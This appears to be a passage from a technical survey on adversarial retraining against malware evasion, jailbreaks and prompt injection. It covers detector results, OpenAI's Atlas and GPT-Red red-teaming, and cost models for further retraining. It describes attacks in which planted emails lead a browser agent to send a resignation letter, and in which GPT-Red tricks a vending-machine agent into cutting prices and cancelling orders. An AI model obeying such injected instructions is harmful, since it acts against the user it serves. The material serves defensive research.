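A defender can sometimes reduce the attacker's options before retraining. PDFRate, another detector that Tong and colleagues tested, uses 135 measurements such as file size and keyword counts, and EvadeML evaded it 98% of the time. The researchers replaced each measurement with a yes-or-no value that records only whether the measurement is zero, and EvadeML then failed every time, without any retraining. Adding a few more copies of a harmless keyword no longer helps the attacker if the file already contains one.

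MalGAN could still fool this simplified detector, so limiting the attacker's options isn't enough if some of them remain untested. Retraining on attacks that searched the 135 yes-or-no values directly, with a restriction described below, stopped MalGAN completely. The limit on the attacker's options also has to hold in practice. The Android detectors that resisted attacks using half the available pieces of code failed when McFadden and colleagues' attacker could also use the other half.

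### Features that an attacker can't change

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malware. For example, a PDF that runs a malicious script when someone opens it needs an object that holds the script. They found eight conserved features among the 6,087 that SL2013 uses, and seven among the 961 in Hidost, its successor.

Ordinary statistics are a poor way to find conserved features. A missing author name may be a good sign of malware, but only because attackers haven't bothered to add one. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved.

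A detector that used only the conserved features resisted EvadeML completely but was too inaccurate for practical use. At a setting that raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to restrict the training attacks. Each attack changes a list of features $x$, starting from a malicious file's features $x_M$, to solve

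$$\min_x\; f(x)+\lambda\lVert x-x_M\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i=x_{M,i}\ \text{for every } i\in S$$

Here $f(x)$ is the detector's suspicion score, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes, and $S$ is the set of conserved features. Without the restriction, the attack can "disguise" a file by removing the malware, and training on such files does little to help the detector recognize real disguises.

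The table shows the share of EvadeML's attacks that failed:

| Attacks used in retraining | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| EvadeML | 96% | 98% |
| Feature changes, no restriction | 62% | 70% |
| Feature changes, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

SL2013 did slightly better against EvadeML when it had trained on EvadeML. But the detectors in the last row, which had trained on neither EvadeML nor MalGAN, also stopped every MalGAN attack. Tong and colleagues did not turn MalGAN's feature lists into PDFs, though an attacker could probably do so by adding objects to a file.

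Conserved features don't guarantee protection, because an attacker may be able to hide them from the detector. Tong and colleagues wrote an attack that spells important PDF keywords in a numerical code that PDFRate doesn't decode. The attack always fooled a version of PDFRate that used only conserved features. A version retrained on all the yes-or-no features, with the conserved ones fixed in the training attacks, still caught 98% of the files. They found this surprising and don't fully explain it. The choice of features can matter too. Fixing only the features related to JavaScript raised SL2013's result to 100% but lowered Hidost's to 53%.

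### Updating faster than attackers adapt

A defender who can't predict the next attack may still be able to stop it soon after it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on jailbreaks, using a guard, a separate model that reads each message before the chatbot does and blocks harmful ones. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of up to six jailbreak strategies. Another language model figured out how each example worked and made 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on these attempts and on ordinary messages.

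This reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new examples of the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on variants missing from the training data. One of these variants hid the request in Morse code, while the training examples used other codes. Most of the benefit depended on the generated examples, without which the average success rate across both tests was 12% instead of about 1.3%. The guard refused only slightly more harmless messages than before.

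One observed example can therefore help a lot if the defender can generate good variations on it. But Peng and colleagues chose the test variants in advance, and nobody searched for new attacks on the updated guard. The 15-fold reduction shows that the guard generalised to nearby attacks, which is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an adaptive attack. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks to evade it.

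*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that looks for inputs unlike its training data and learns from them. The guard blocked every test jailbreak after a median of two updates, half as many as the public model LlamaGuard needed with the same kind of training.

A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose attackers need $a$ days after each update to find a new attack, and the defender then needs $d$ days to notice it and release a fix. The system is vulnerable for this share of the time:

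$$\frac{d}{a+d}$$

With $a=10$ and $d=2$, that is about 17%. Doubling the attackers' search time or halving the defender's response time reduces it to 9%. Retraining can double the search time, and better monitoring can halve the response time.

The calculation assumes that the defender notices successful attacks. Peng and colleagues also point out that rapid response suits low-stakes failures, where the defender can fix a weakness before much harm builds up. It is a poor main defence if a single harmful answer could cause a disaster.

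### OpenAI's retraining loop for Atlas

OpenAI tries to find new attacks on its Atlas browser before outsiders do. Atlas contains an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so any web page or email it reads may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop with three main steps:

1. An attacker model proposes an injection and tries it in a simulator, which returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before submitting it, and reinforcement learning rewards it for success.
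2. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks it finds, giving priority to those that currently succeed.
3. OpenAI releases the retrained agent and uses the same attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

Focusing on current failures keeps the training attacks up to date, which one-shot retraining doesn't do. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

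In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. The Decoder reports that the updated agent notices this injection and asks the user what to do. This check replayed one known attack without searching for new ones.

In its December 2025 account, OpenAI says that its attacker found strategies its human testers had missed and that the loop can reduce real-world risk, but it doesn't measure the reduction or give attack success rates from before or after the update. According to Tech Digest, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams aimed at people. If so, OpenAI will have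 to keep repeating the loop and judge each round by how much harm it prevents before the next attack.

Outsiders could still find attacks six months later. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas.

### Measurements from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker model it trained against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of unfamiliar test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

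OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions. One kind of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

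These are large improvements, but the 0.05% probably overstates the protection against a new attacker. GPT-Red finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It can adjust an attack to the model it is targeting, but it learned its general strategies on other models. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. OpenAI writes in its technical paper on GPT-Red that "robustness remains far from solved".

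Direct injections also matter less for a browser, which mostly faces instructions hidden in other people's content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for a later model, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

Anthropic's models have improved too. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The comparison doesn't separate adversarial training from other changes between the two models.

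Results for Google's models depend on the attacker. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. But Google's own adaptive attacks succeeded against another Gemini 4 model, Argon.

### What an attack costs the attacker

An attack's success rate is measured at one level of effort. A defence can leave that rate almost unchanged and still make attackers work harder, as MetaSecAlign did. Defenders should therefore also record how many queries, how much computation and how much skill a successful attack takes.

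*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports both the attack success rate and the attacker's computation for a new jailbreak detector. The strongest attacker, who knew exactly how the detector worked, succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This detector didn't depend on adversarial retraining, but reporting the same two measurements would make retraining results more useful.

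Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on how often they can reuse the attack. If finding it costs $C$, and it works on $N$ victims who are each worth $G$ to the attacker, the attack pays when

$$N\,G > C$$

Suppose retraining raises the cost of finding an injection from $10 to $130, and each victim is worth $50. If the attacker needs a new search for every victim, the attack loses money. If one injection works on 1,000 victims, the search costs 13 cents per victim and the increase hardly matters. Retraining can then help only if it stops the injection before it reaches many people.

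Skill works the same way. Finding a new attack may take an expert, but once the expert publishes it, anyone can copy it.

Limits on queries have a similar weakness, because attackers can practise elsewhere. OpenAI let GPT-Red develop attacks on a simulated copy of an AI agent that runs a vending machine. GPT-Red then used them on the real machine, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. The failed attempts all took place in the simulation, so the real machine's operator could not have noticed them. Query limits deter attackers more when attackers have to practise on the real system, where repeated failures may also expose them.

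### What retraining costs the defender

The most direct drawback of adversarial retraining is that the model may reject harmless inputs. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, measured how this problem grows with the strength of adversarial training. Their detector checks each sentence of a document before an agent reads it and removes those that look malicious. It bases its decision on what the sentence means and how well it fits the user's request and the surrounding text.

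Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ measures the detector's errors on the original training data, which already contains injections. $L_{\text{attack}}$ measures its errors on reworded injections, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of those errors. A language model wrote the reworded injections once, before training, and did not search for ones that fooled the detector.

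For the adaptive test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each injection over six rounds and learned from the results. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to attack. It worked on two sets of tasks, AgentDojo and the longer, more complicated AgentDyn:

| $\alpha$ | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo adaptive attacks | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
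| No detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On AgentDojo, $\alpha=0.05$ stopped all the adaptive attacks, but when not under attack, the agent completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks than with the untrained setting, $\alpha=0$. On AgentDyn, $\alpha=0.05$ left the agent almost useless even without attacks.

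Static attacks on AgentDojo never succeeded at any of these settings, so a defender who tested only with them would have seen that fewer tasks were completed but would have missed the benefit.

Encouragingly, training on a fixed list of reworded injections helped against an adaptive attacker. The small detector may have learned something general from the variety of wordings, but the attacker's search was also modest, at six rounds of rewriting.

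The best setting for adversarial training depends on the task, because a single setting would be too weak for some tasks and too disruptive for others. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training made an agent much safer on banking tasks with almost no loss of useful work. On GitHub tasks, the agent did much less useful work and was only slightly safer.

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) describe a case where retraining was not worth doing in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*. They ran 20 rounds of PGD attacks and retraining on support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a gap as possible. The average error on ordinary examples rose from 0.02% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two equally common classes. Versions with curved boundaries lost accuracy as they became more robust, while those with straight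 boundaries stayed accurate but gained little robustness. Some old attacks still worked after retraining, and the researchers found a strong new one in milliseconds.

The size of the allowed changes probably explains part of this failure. The attacker could shift every measurement by one standard deviation. With two classes of equal size, one standard deviation is at least half the distance between the class averages, so a shifted malicious example may look much like an ordinary harmless one. A detector trained to flag the shifted examples therefore risks flagging harmless ones too. The result is evidence against retraining on changes that large, but weaker evidence about retraining under tighter limits.

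Retraining also takes computation and maintenance. Each round adds examples that later rounds must process. Meyers and colleagues call the growth in computing time exponential in their abstract, but in their results they report that training time grew linearly over the 20 rounds. At a much larger scale, OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as some of its largest comparable training runs. Every new version also needs testing for lost accuracy and for old attacks that work again. McFadden and colleagues' malware detectors lost accuracy at first.

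### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A defender can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit the damage they can do. For example, an agent that can read email but not send it can't forward anything, even if it accepts an injected instruction to do so. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording.

Liu and colleagues' comparison includes Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take. On AgentDojo, static attacks on an agent with Progent succeeded 7.9% of the time and adaptive ones 7.8%, so rewording gave the attacker no advantage. PIGuard, which filters text, stopped every static attack but let 26.7% of the adaptive ones succeed.

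Restrictions can make an agent less useful too. Progent hardly affected the simpler AgentDojo tasks, but on AgentDyn it cut the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. Restrictions work best when the defender knows in advance what the agent will need to do.

Combining the two approaches can work better than either alone. In 129 browser scenarios that The Decoder describes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. None succeeded when one safeguard scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Zero successes in 129 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if future attacks resemble the tested ones.

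The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a similar point about a test in which some 6,000 injection attempts failed. He accepts that training seems to make attacks much harder, but advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, and to check purchases and emails before approving them.

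### Deciding whether to retrain again

A defender can decide on another round as follows:

1. **Attack the current model.** Run new searches with at least two different methods and replay the old attacks. Record the success rate and the cost of each attack. If everything fails, try a stronger search before concluding that the model is safe.
2. **Limit the worst damage first.** If one successful attack could cause irreversible harm, remove the permission that makes it possible or require a person's approval. Don't wait for retraining to fix it.
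3. **Collect variations.** Generate different versions of each successful attack, and keep one family out of training for testing. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most successful setting of an attack method can miss prompts that other settings jailbreak, so fixing only that setting leaves gaps.
4. **Retrain a trial copy.** Keep the ordinary data and the attacks from earlier rounds.
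5. **Attack the copy.** Repeat the searches with the same budget and then with a larger one. Measure false alarms and performance on ordinary tasks as well.
6. **Compare the benefit with the cost.** Release the copy if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of retraining and the extra false alarms.

For the last step, let $A$ be the number of attacks the defender expects before the next update, and let retraining reduce their success rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$. Let $B$ be the number of harmless inputs over the same period, and let the false-alarm rate rise from $f_0$ to $f_1$. If a successful attack costs $H$, a false alarm costs $F$ and the round itself costs $K$, retraining is worthwhile when

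$$A(p_0-p_1)H > B(f_1-f_0)F+K$$

Suppose a company expects 200 attacks and a million harmless messages in a month. Retraining would lower the attack success rate from 40% to 25%, preventing 30 successful attacks, but raise the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, adding 1,000 false alarms. If each false alarm costs $2 and retraining costs $10,000, the total cost is $12,000. Retraining pays for itself if a successful attack costs more than $400.

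The estimate of $p_1$ should come from the new searches in step 5. The benefit may not last the whole month. If attackers regain their old success rate after a quarter of the month, retraining prevents only 7.5 successful attacks, and each would have to cost more than $1,600 to justify the round.
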